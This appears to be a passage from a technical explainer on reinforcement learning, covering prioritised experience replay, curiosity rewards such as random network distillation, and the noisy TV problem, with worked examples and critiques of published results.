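Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, tested prioritising in a setting designed to favour it, a chain of 50 states. The agent starts at the left end, moves left or right, and receives a single reward of 1 when it reaches the right end. They compared uniform sampling with the original algorithm and with a naive version that draws transitions in direct proportion to their TD errors, without importance weights. They also tried a version designed to filter out noise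 in the TD error.

In the prediction task, the agent moved at random and only had to learn the value of each state. When it stored these values in a table with one entry per state, all three prioritised versions learned faster than uniform sampling. With a small neural network, the advantage shrank, and the naive version's error rose early in training before falling again.

In the control task, the agent had to learn to reach the goal quickly. Prioritising did not help here, even with a table, where the original algorithm only matched uniform sampling and the other two versions did worse. With neural networks, the results of 50 runs overlapped too much to rank the methods. Panahi and colleagues then ran each method 100 times on four standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and no prioritised version learned faster than uniform sampling.

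These problems are tiny compared with Atari games, so the results don't overturn Rainbow's, but they do cast doubt on the usual explanation for why prioritising works. If its main benefit were to spread knowledge of rewards quickly back to earlier states, it should have helped an agent find its way along a chain with one reward at the end.

### The overestimation loop

Panahi and colleagues suggest that the naive version's early rise in error comes from a feedback loop. At the start, the transition that reaches the reward has an unusually large TD error, so the sampler draws it repeatedly. Each update raises the estimated value of the state just before the goal. A neural network, unlike a table, shares parameters across states, so nearby estimates rise too, often far above their true values.

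Bootstrapping then spreads the mistake. When the agent moves at random with a discount of 0.99, the true value of a state is about 0.24 ten steps from the goal and about 0.21 eleven steps away. If both estimates are correct, the step from the farther state to the nearer one has a TD error of 0.03. If the network has wrongly raised the nearer state's estimate to 0.6, the TD error for the same step becomes 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.21 = 0.38, even though the farther state's estimate is still correct.

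This transition now counts as more surprising, so the sampler draws it more often. The updates then raise a correct estimate towards a false target, the network spreads that increase to other states, and the cycle moves back along the chain. Uniform sampling is less vulnerable because it mostly draws other transitions, whose updates can lower inflated estimates.

Panahi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a target network, which slows the spread of new errors through bootstrapping. Refreshing the network every 100 updates reduced the early spike in error, and refreshing it every 500 reduced the spike further. But old targets also delay accurate information about the reward, so the naive version still did only slightly better than uniform sampling.

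The original algorithm avoided the spike without a target network. Its importance weights shrink the updates from transitions it draws often, its α reduces the differences between priorities, and the implementation that Panahi and colleagues used mixes in a few uniform draws. All of these bring it closer to uniform sampling, which may be why the two often performed similarly.

### Stale priorities

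The algorithm updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. With a million transitions in the buffer and one batch of 32 every four steps, the average transition waits 31,250 batches, or 125,000 steps, between updates. A transition drawn a tenth as often would wait 1.25 million steps on average, longer than it stays in the buffer.

A priority that is too low can last longer than one that is too high, because priorities are updated when transitions are sampled, and low-priority transitions are rarely sampled. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) points out that a transition stored with a small TD error can become important later as the value estimates change. In Blind Cliffwalk, for example, the agent learns nothing from the early steps until information about the reward has propagated back to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*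 (2026), a textbook, warns that if priorities aren't refreshed, the sampler may end up choosing transitions based on old errors instead of current ones.

A related problem affects new transitions, which enter the buffer with the highest priority recorded so far. *Predictive PER* (2020) notes that this maximum never falls. If an early error of 2.0 set the maximum and typical errors later drop to 0.1, the sampler will be six times as likely to pick a new transition as a typical one until the new one is first replayed, even if it is unsurprising. *Predictive PER* instead bases each new transition's initial priority on its actual TD error. It also clips extreme errors and trains a separate network to predict TD errors, which gives smoother priorities.

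Schaul and colleagues had suggested a bonus for transitions that the sampler had not drawn for a long time. Panahi and colleagues addressed stale priorities more thoroughly by recalculating every priority in the buffer at regular intervals, as often as every ten steps. This helped the naive version slightly when it used a table, but it didn't help with neural networks or reduce the early overestimation. Stale priorities therefore can't explain the poor results on the chain. They could still matter on Atari, where the buffer is 125 times as large as in this test.

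### Repairs

Recent methods mostly keep the sampling loop and change how priority is calculated. Some are designed to separate useful errors from noise. Others rank transitions by how novel they are or by how badly a model of the environment predicted them, as in Curious Replay and *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026). *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts prioritised replay to language models.

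Pleiss and colleagues tackle the false targets behind the overestimation loop. Their method, ReaPER, trusts a TD error less when the agent also made large errors later in the same episode, since the target depends on the agent's estimates of what comes later. For step t of an episode, they define reliability as

Rₜ = 1 − (sum of |δ| after step t) / (sum of |δ| over the whole episode)

The priority is Rₜ^ω × |δₜ|^α, where ω controls how much reliability matters. Suppose an episode has TD errors of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, in that order. The error of 0.5 has a reliability of 1 − 0.2/2.7 = 0.93. If the order were reversed, the error of 2.0 would come after the 0.5 and lower its reliability to 1 − 2.0/2.7 = 0.26. The last step of an episode always has a reliability of 1, because its target contains only the actual reward. The agent therefore tends to learn the end of an episode first and work backwards.

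In 20 runs on each of three small control problems, ReaPER reached a set score in fewer steps than ordinary prioritised replay: 17% fewer on Acrobot, 21% on LunarLander and 33% on CartPole. On ten Atari games, it had a higher peak score in eight and tied in two, with a median improvement of 23%. The improvement grew to 35% when the agent received only one frame at a time, which doesn't show which way things are moving. Pleiss and colleagues chose ReaPER's settings by trying three combinations on one game, but ran ordinary prioritised replay with the settings recommended in 2015.

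They also offer a proof that ReaPER should do at least as well as ordinary prioritised replay, which should do at least as well as uniform sampling. The proof assumes that later TD errors limit how wrong a target can be, and that the agent follows a fixed policy, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy. This difference may be why the proof doesn't match the control results of Panahi and colleagues, in which uniform sampling beat two prioritised versions even when the agent stored its values in a table.

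The two groups' experiments also disagree. Pleiss and colleagues' percentages imply that ordinary prioritised replay needed 10% to 20% fewer steps than uniform sampling, but Panahi and colleagues found no benefit on two of the same three problems. One difference is that Panahi and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method separately, while Pleiss and colleagues used the same rate for all methods on these problems. Part of the apparent benefit of prioritising may therefore depend on how well the shared rate suited each method. The Panahi comparison is fairer in this respect and used five times as many runs.

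Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Prediction Error Prioritisation in Experience Replay*, remove bootstrapping from the priority. Their agent learns to predict the immediate reward of each action and sets each experience's priority to the gap between the predicted and actual reward. They tested it on six simulated robots using TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. The table shows average final scores over ten runs.

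| Robot | Reward-error priority | TD-error priority | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,522 | 5,169 | 5,177 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,572 | 5,468 | 6,036 |
| Ant | 3,791 | 3,043 | 3,248 |
| Walker2d | 4,332 | 3,756 | 4,077 |
| Hopper | 3,465 | 2,987 | 3,104 |
| Swimmer | 87 | 90 | 75 |

Prioritising by TD error scored below uniform sampling on five of the six robots, and the reward-error priority beat uniform sampling on all six. But the 95% intervals overlap even for HalfCheetah, where the gap is widest (9,572 ± 2,880 against 6,036 ± 3,239). With SAC, another standard algorithm, the reward-error priority had the highest score on four of the six. Uniform sampling's Humanoid score is 5,177.45 under both algorithms, which suggests a copying error in one set of results.

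Yamani and colleagues' agent also learns to predict rewards and next states, which could improve its performance regardless of how it samples transitions. Prioritising by reward error can also neglect transitions the agent still needs to learn from. In Blind Cliffwalk, it would favour the one rewarded transition, but once the agent could predict that reward, every priority would be close to zero. Nothing would then direct replay to the earlier steps, whose values the agent still had to learn.

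Many continuous-control agents, including TD3, have an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their value. The actor shifts towards actions with high estimated values, so transitions whose values the critic estimates poorly can push it in the wrong direction. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) therefore trains the critic on transitions with large TD errors and the actor on transitions with small ones, and both also train on some uniformly sampled transitions. In tests by Yamani and colleagues, this method beat uniform sampling on three of six robots with TD3 and on five of six with SAC.

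### Gain times need

These repairs all look for a better measure of how much the agent can learn from a transition. In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018) argue that this is only half of what matters. Their theory is about replay in animals. When a rat pauses or sleeps, brain cells that were active along its earlier route often fire again in rapid sequence, sometimes in the original order and sometimes in reverse. Schaul and colleagues cite evidence that rodents more often replay experiences that involved rewards or large TD errors.

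Mattar and Daw propose that the value of replaying a memory is the product of two quantities:

priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from a state because replay changes what it does there. Let π_old and π_new be the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the update, and Q_new the updated action values:

gain = Σₐ [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] × Q_new(s, a)

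Need measures how often, and how soon, the animal will be in that state. It adds up the probabilities of being there at each future step, with later steps counting for less:

need = Σᵢ γⁱ × P(the animal is in state s after i steps)

Suppose a rat at a junction values turning left at 5 and turning right at 4, so it always turns left. If replay raises the value of turning right to 8, the rat switches, and the gain is 8 − 5 = 3. If replay raises the value of turning left from 5 to 9, the rat still turns left, and the gain is zero. Both updates correct an error of 4, so a sampler that ranks memories by TD error would give them equal priority.

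Memories with the same gain can have different priorities because their need differs. With a discount of 0.9, a junction that the rat will pass once, two steps from now, has a need of 0.81. A gain of 3 there gives a priority of 2.4. If the junction were 20 steps away, its need would be 0.12 and its priority 0.4. A junction the rat will never visit again has a priority of zero, however wrong the rat's estimates for it are.

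TD error therefore approximates only gain, and does so imperfectly, because a large correction may not change any decision. Prioritised replay accounts for need only indirectly, because frequently visited states take up more of the buffer, and past visits become a worse guide to future ones as the policy changes. The imperfect match between TD error and gain may help explain why prioritising helped Panahi and colleagues' agents with prediction but not with control. Correcting a state's value is useful for prediction even if no decision changes, but it helps with control only if it leads the agent to act better.

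The theory also explains the direction of replay. When a rat finds an unexpected reward, gain is high along the path it has just taken, starting from the end, so replay runs backwards. Before the rat sets off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards. TD error alone can produce backward replay, as in Blind Cliffwalk, but it doesn't explain why the rat would rehearse the route ahead.

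Gain and need are hard to use as priorities because calculating gain exactly requires making the update first, and calculating need requires predicting where the agent will go. Mattar and Daw calculated both in small simulated mazes and did not claim that the brain does it the same way. Their measure of gain also ignores an update's effect on earlier decisions. In the example, raising the value of turning left to 9 has no gain at the junction, but it could change an earlier decision about whether to go there.

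## Curiosity rewards: paying an agent to find the unfamiliar

Prioritised replay samples only from transitions the agent has already collected. If an agent has never reached the end of Blind Cliffwalk, its buffer contains no reward, and changing the replay order will not add one. Curiosity rewards act earlier in the learning loop. The agent receives them for reaching unfamiliar states, which changes its policy and therefore the experience it collects.

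A reward that the agent computes for itself is an intrinsic reward. The agent adds it to the reward of the task:

r = r_task + ηb

Here b is the bonus and η sets its scale. A larger η makes the agent give up more task reward for novelty.

Adding a bonus can change which policy is best. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives the standard exception, a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum of these bonuses along a path, the Φ terms for intermediate states cancel, leaving only those for the first and last states. Curiosity bonuses generally lack this form, so designers rely on the bonus shrinking as the agent learns, so that the task reward eventually dominates.

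### Four ways to compute the bonus

The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has visited state s a total of n times, then

b = 1/√n

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Suppose a room that the agent has visited 100 times gives a task reward of 0.2, and a new room gives none. If the bonus is multiplied by η = 0.5, the familiar room gives 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The new room gives 0.50 on the first visit, 0.35 on the second, 0.29 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth. An agent that considered only immediate reward would visit the new room about four times and then go back.

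Counting fails in video games, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Yuan describes a substitute, the pseudo-count, which uses a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let p be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and p′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. The pseudo-count is

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the probability rises from 0.04 to 0.05, the pseudo-count is 3.8 and the bonus is 0.51. A screen that resembles many earlier ones barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high even if the agent has never seen that exact screen.

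In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a bonus based on the error in predicting the next state. Modern versions first convert each screen s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). A network f then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action:

b = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

If the network predicts features of (0.2, 0.5) and the next state has (0.6, 0.2), the bonus is the squared error, 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With practice the prediction might improve to (0.5, 0.3), and the bonus would fall to 0.02. The bonus stays high wherever the next state is random or too complicated for the network to learn to predict.

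The choice of features determines what counts as an error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained the features using a second network, which received φ(s) and φ(s′) and had to predict which action the agent had taken in between. A cloud drifting across the background does not help with that prediction, so training does not push the features to include it. But the features may also omit things that matter to the agent but that it can't immediately affect.

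Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, involves no forecast at all. It uses a network g with random parameters that never change, and trains a second network ĝ to copy g's output on the states the agent visits:

b = ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖²

The output of g is meaningless, but ĝ can copy it accurately only for states similar to those it has trained on, so the error measures novelty. A coin toss that the agent has watched many times stops producing a reward, because heads and tails are both familiar. In principle, a powerful enough learner could copy g perfectly everywhere, and new states would then produce no reward. Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test whether the error tracks novelty. They trained ĝ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its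 error on new images of that digit was higher when it had trained on fewer examples.

The last bonus comes from disagreement within an ensemble, a set of K networks that all learn to predict the next state but start from different random parameters. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

b = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is their average prediction. If three networks predict that an object will land at positions 2, 5 and 8, the bonus is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. Suppose the object actually lands at 0 or 10 with equal probability. With enough data, all three networks predict the average, 5, and the bonus falls to zero, whereas the squared prediction error stays at 25 forever. Disagreement also doesn't depend on what happens next, so an agent can calculate it for actions it is only considering.

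A shrinking bonus can also make the agent stop exploring too early. Yuan describes a method called Never Give Up, which adds a bonus for states that differ from those in a short-term memory. The program erases this memory at the start of each episode, so the agent always gets a bonus for visiting varied states, however well it knows the environment.

### Games without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how far curiosity can take an agent that has no task reward. They trained agents on next-state prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only for evaluation. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

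The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, each hit also left a more complicated pattern of bricks, which made the game harder to predict.

The curious agents outscored random play on 75% of the Atari games when their features were trained by working out the action, and on 70% when the features came from a fixed random network. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Random play is a weak baseline, and the curious agents scored below it on a few games, such as Ice Hockey. On Super Mario Bros., however, an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

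Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. Novelty and score therefore tend to rise together, which makes games a favourable test. In Pong, though, the curious agent's rallies kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned.

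Curiosity helped more clearly when added to a rare task reward. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end, agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time.

Skills learned from curiosity also carried over to new levels of Mario, within limits. Agents trained on the first level learned the second faster than agents starting from scratch. On the third, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with learned features had an advantage.

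### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of curiosity bonuses is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Before RND, the best agents that learned without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state found about half of the first level's 24 rooms. An agent that used pseudo-counts explored 15.

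Burda and colleagues trained their RND agent on both the score and the bonus, but treated the end of a game differently for each. They counted future bonuses across games, because an agent whose bonuses stopped at "game over" would avoid a risky jump towards a secret room, even though after dying it would only have to play back to the same place. If future points also carried over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat, so they counted points only within the current game. The agent therefore learned separate value estimates for points and bonuses, and added them together.

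The table shows average scores at the end of training, after about two billion frames of play (more than a year at normal speed). The agent rewarded for next-state error differed from the RND agent only in what its network had to predict.

| Game | RND | Next-state error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
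| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference on three of the six games. On Montezuma's Revenge, a bonus based on next-state prediction error did worse than no bonus, because the agent kept moving between two rooms, where randomness in the controls kept its predictions wrong. In 2018, RND was the first method to beat the average human score on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one longer run, the agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once.

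Even with the RND bonus, the agent rarely reached the final room of that level. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door and is then used up. The final room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The bonus was too small to make saving keys worthwhile, so the agent found the solution only by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

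### Comparisons with people

People often explore well without any reward, so their behaviour might show which bonus to use. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several agents in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and survive in a landscape that changes with each game. The participants learned the controls but received no goal or score, and played for up to 20 minutes, while the agents trained for a million steps.

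Two agents had curiosity rewards, one for crossing from familiar into novel territory (as measured by RND) and one for visiting diverse states. A third received rewards for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Adults explored better than both agents with curiosity rewards on every measure, while the agent with achievement rewards roughly matched adults on achievements per game. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. Prior knowledge probably explains part of this gap, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

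Lidayan and colleagues then tested how three quantities related to people's success:

- entropy, here the diversity of the states a player visited;
- information gain, which they approximated from how often a player had tried each action in each state;
- empowerment, the amount of control a player has over what happens next.

Empowerment in a state is the maximum mutual information between action and next state, over all possible ways of choosing actions. If four buttons reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is 2 bits. If they all lead to the same outcome, it is zero.

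People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no significant relationship with success. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents should seek variety first and control later.

This is weak evidence about what motivates people. The study's definition of a state includes the materials and tools a player holds, so making progress in the game automatically creates new states and raises entropy. Total empowerment is a sum over states, so it also tends to rise as a player reaches more of them. The study's measure of information gain is a count that rises when a player tries a new action, even if the action has no effect, so we can learn little from it about information gain as defined earlier.

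Researchers can test a motive more directly by building it into some agents and leaving it out of others. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) did this in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Each simulated robot has wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. It receives commands such as "push left red cone", built from six verbs, six colours and five objects. The researchers trained the robots on 60 of the 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120.

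The curiosity bonus was the Bayesian surprise of each observation, based on the robot's beliefs about the hidden state of its surroundings. After 60,000 training episodes, curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots without the bonus. But the robots without the bonus reached 80.8% after training for twice as long. Curiosity therefore roughly doubled the speed of learning but made little difference to how well the robots could eventually perform.

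A likely reason for the faster learning is that a voice named any goal the robot achieved, even one it had not been told to achieve. A robot that experimented could therefore learn what other commands meant. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a release from the researchers' institute in Okinawa, describes robots knocking objects over midway through training, although no task required it. Curiosity could not make up for a lack of variety in the commands. When the vocabulary allowed only 48 commands, curious robots succeeded on 29% of those they had not trained on.

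### Curiosity in the replay buffer

A curiosity reward leads an agent to collect new experience, but the agent may still fail to learn from that experience if it rarely replays it. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) from its replay buffer and trains its policy on imagined experience from that model. The study used a version of Dreamer called Plan2Explore, whose only reward is disagreement within an ensemble.

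Plan2Explore explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. It then took ten times longer to touch the ball than when the ball had been there from the start, whereas animals investigate a new object faster if they have already explored the place without it. Even after the agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, its model could not represent the ball properly, because uniform sampling kept training the model mostly on the empty arena.

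Curious Replay gives stored transition i the priority

pᵢ = cβ^v + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α

where v is the number of earlier times the agent has replayed the transition and L is the world model's loss on it. With the published settings, c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, the first term is 10,000 when the agent updates the priority after the first replay, about 400 after the tenth and about 11 after the twentieth. New transitions therefore get a burst of training, after which priority depends increasingly on how badly the model predicts them.

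With this change, the agent took less than a sixth as long to touch the ball. Its reward formula was the same, so the improvement came from choosing better memories to train the model on. Prioritising by TD error helped only slightly.

Kauvar and colleagues also tested agents with a task reward. In Crafter, Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5% to 19.4%, while prioritising by TD error raised it to 17.0%. Curious Replay scored 17.3% with only its loss term and 16.2% with only its count term, so both terms contributed. People score about 50%. Curiosity alone works much less well in Crafter than in some Atari games. Plan2Explore, which had no task reward, scored only 2.7% even with Curious Replay.

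Curious Replay's advantage largely disappeared when the environment stayed the same. Across 20 standard control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without it. Adding Curious Replay to the older DreamerV2 lowered its average from 716 to 644. Curious Replay helped with complicated movements, such as making a four-legged robot run, but hurt performance on tasks with rare rewards, such as swinging up a pendulum.

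Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration in Image-Based Reinforcement*, add a novelty score to a surprise score and use the sum to set each transition's replay priority. In one version, the agent also receives the sum as a bonus reward. An autoencoder compresses each image and then reconstructs it, and novelty is 1 minus the similarity between the image and its reconstruction. Surprise is the squared error of an ensemble's average prediction of the next compressed image.

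Yamani and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with five runs each. Using the signal for replay alone matched or beat the other replay methods on four tasks, and using it for both replay and the bonus gave the best results overall. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, adding the bonus to TD-error replay made learning worse. They suggest that the two signals conflicted because the agent was seeking one kind of experience and replaying another.

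Prioritising by novelty alone worked better than prioritising by surprise alone on most tasks. However, reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of novelty, because a simple image may be easy to reconstruct even when it is new, and a cluttered one may be hard to reconstruct even when it is familiar. The method also adds novelty, surprise and task reward without scale factors, so their relative weights depend on their units. The paper shows learning curves but no final scores, which makes the size of the benefit hard to judge.

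### Agents that avoid surprise

Some researchers have built agents with the opposite incentive. The best-known method is SMiRL (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), which Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent keeps a model p of the states it has met so far and receives the reward

r = log p(s)

This is surprisal with the sign reversed, so the agent earns least in the states it finds least familiar.

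SMiRL is meant for environments that become disordered on their own. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, so an agent that does nothing soon faces a crowded board unlike the earlier ones. SMiRL agents learned to clear rows because this keeps the board familiar. A curiosity reward is less useful there, since new arrangements of blocks appear without any effort.

The standard objection, known as the dark room problem, is that an agent acting only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room, where everything is predictable, and stay there. Animals plainly do not live this way. The objection began as a criticism of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their sensory surprise low.

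One reply is that a real dark room does not stay predictable, because an animal that remains there gets hungry and its bodily sensations change. This reply works for animals and for agents in environments like Tetris, but a robot with a permanent power supply could stay in the room indefinitely.

Friston and colleagues give the more general answer that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Evolution has led animals to expect to be fed, warm and active, so a long stay in the dark would be very surprising to them. This avoids the objection by building the animal's goals into its expectations. An engineer who did the same for a robot would still have to specify those goals, much as when writing a task reward, because minimising surprise would not supply them.

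Tinker and colleagues, among others, use separate objectives for learning and action. They train a robot's world model to keep Bayesian surprise small, but reward its policy for making that surprise large. In a dark room, observations soon stop changing the robot's beliefs, so the bonus falls to zero and the robot can earn more by leaving. This solves the dark-room problem, but only by rewarding the robot for curiosity.

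## Telling learnable surprise from noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning that reward from a television showing static. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

A better model does not stop noise from attracting the agent because, as Burda and colleagues explain, even a perfect model of a random transition has an average surprisal equal to the transition's entropy. A television that switches at random among eight channels gives 3 bits of surprisal per switch, however long the agent watches. An unexplored room may give more at first, but its surprisal falls as the agent learns the room, until the television is the best source of reward left. Errors can be just as persistent without true randomness if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple, or information about the state is missing.

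Burda and colleagues did not see this trap in their games, so they built one. They took a nine-room maze in which curious agents had typically learned to reach a distant goal every time, and added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, though in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents also received a task reward at the goal, which probably helped because it gave an agent that happened to find the goal a reason to go back that a curiosity reward alone would not provide.

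### Noise the agent can trigger

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise, which is present whatever the agent does, from action-triggered noise, which appears when the agent acts, for example by pressing a button on a remote control.

The difference matters for the features that Pathak and colleagues trained to identify which action the agent had taken. These features can leave out state noise, such as a flickering wall, because the agent cannot affect it. But if a button changes the channel, comparing the picture before and after reveals whether the agent pressed the button. Training then pushes the features to include the picture, even though the agent controls only when it changes and the next picture is random.

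Random network distillation (RND) can also fail. It soon stops rewarding an agent for watching coin flips, but a television with a large enough supply of pictures keeps showing unfamiliar ones. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues tested this in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021) by adding an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs. RND and the action-based features both worked well without this action, but both were vulnerable to it.

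Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through a maze robbing banks, and leaving the maze moves the banks to random places. A curious agent with action-based features learned to drive in and out continually while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the new bank locations or the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the car covered much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

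### The same fault in replay

Prioritised replay has the same weakness. The average squared TD error is the squared error of the value estimate plus the variance of the target, and learning can remove only the error of the estimate.

Suppose the agent's estimate for one action is exactly right, but the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The average absolute TD error stays at 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6, however long the agent trains. Another transition has no noise and a learnable error of 1. If each replay removes a tenth of the remaining error, the error falls to 0.35 after ten replays and 0.01 after 44. With the usual exponent of α = 0.6, the sampler would then draw a noisy transition with an error of 1.6 about 21 times as often as the one the agent has learned.

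An ordinary replay buffer makes this worse because it stores the reward the agent received. If that reward was 4 above average, the transition's error stays at 4 as long as the agent's estimate of the average is correct. Replaying the transition repeats the same sample and adds no new information about the average.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be. For a state described by a single number, let e² be the squared prediction error and σ² the variance the network predicts. The training loss is

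loss = e² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ²

Predicting a large variance reduces the first term but raises the second. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. The curiosity bonus is what remains after subtraction:

b = e² − ησ²

For the object that lands at 0 or 10 with equal probability, the squared error stays at 25 and the learned variance is also 25. With η = 1, the bonus falls to zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2 in the Mario and Space Invaders tests. This makes the bonus −25, which penalises the agent for watching noise.

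Their agent explored gridworlds of four and six rooms almost as well with a remote-controlled source of noise as without one. The same noise greatly reduced the number of states an ordinary curious agent visited. In Mario and Space Invaders, their agent beat RND and the action-based features when the photographs were available, but did worse than both when they were not. In Bank Heist, it covered more of the maze but scored fewer points.

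The method takes little compute because it needs only one network with two outputs, but the network cannot directly distinguish noise from predictable patterns it has not yet learned. If it has not learned a predictable motion, it can reduce its loss by predicting a large variance for that motion, which removes the reward for learning it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not isolate the noise exactly. They also warn that variance estimates become less reliable in states unlike the training data, which are the states a curious agent is supposed to find.

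### Rewarding progress

An agent can also be rewarded for the fall in its prediction error instead of the error itself. Mavor-Parker and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing this in 1991 as the first solution to the noisy TV problem. If practice reduces an error from 0.9 to 0.7, the agent's learning progress is 0.2. If its error in predicting a noisy television stays at 25, its progress is zero.

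To measure progress, the agent has to compare its current model with an earlier one. Hou and colleagues do this in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation, and a second, the error model, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

b = g(o, a) − log E

where E is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation and g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the previous model's log error for observation o and action a. If the expected error was 0.2 and the current error is 0.1, the bonus is log 2, or 0.69. On pure noise, individual bonuses vary from step to step but average about zero once the error model is accurate.

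Hou and colleagues average over possible earlier models instead of keeping a copy of the old network, which would seem simpler. They show that comparing two particular models can give a negative bonus even when the data were informative, because the old model may have happened to do well on that observation. Their theorem shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that one is zero exactly when the other is. Two observations could still have bonuses in the opposite order to their information gains, so the theorem doesn't prove that more information always brings a larger bonus, as their description of the bonus as a "monotone indicator" of information gain suggests.

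Hou and colleagues tested LPM on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonuses for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps and gave larger bonuses to the random pairs in the meantime.

They then used a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. The table shows average coverage over five runs.

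| Curiosity bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

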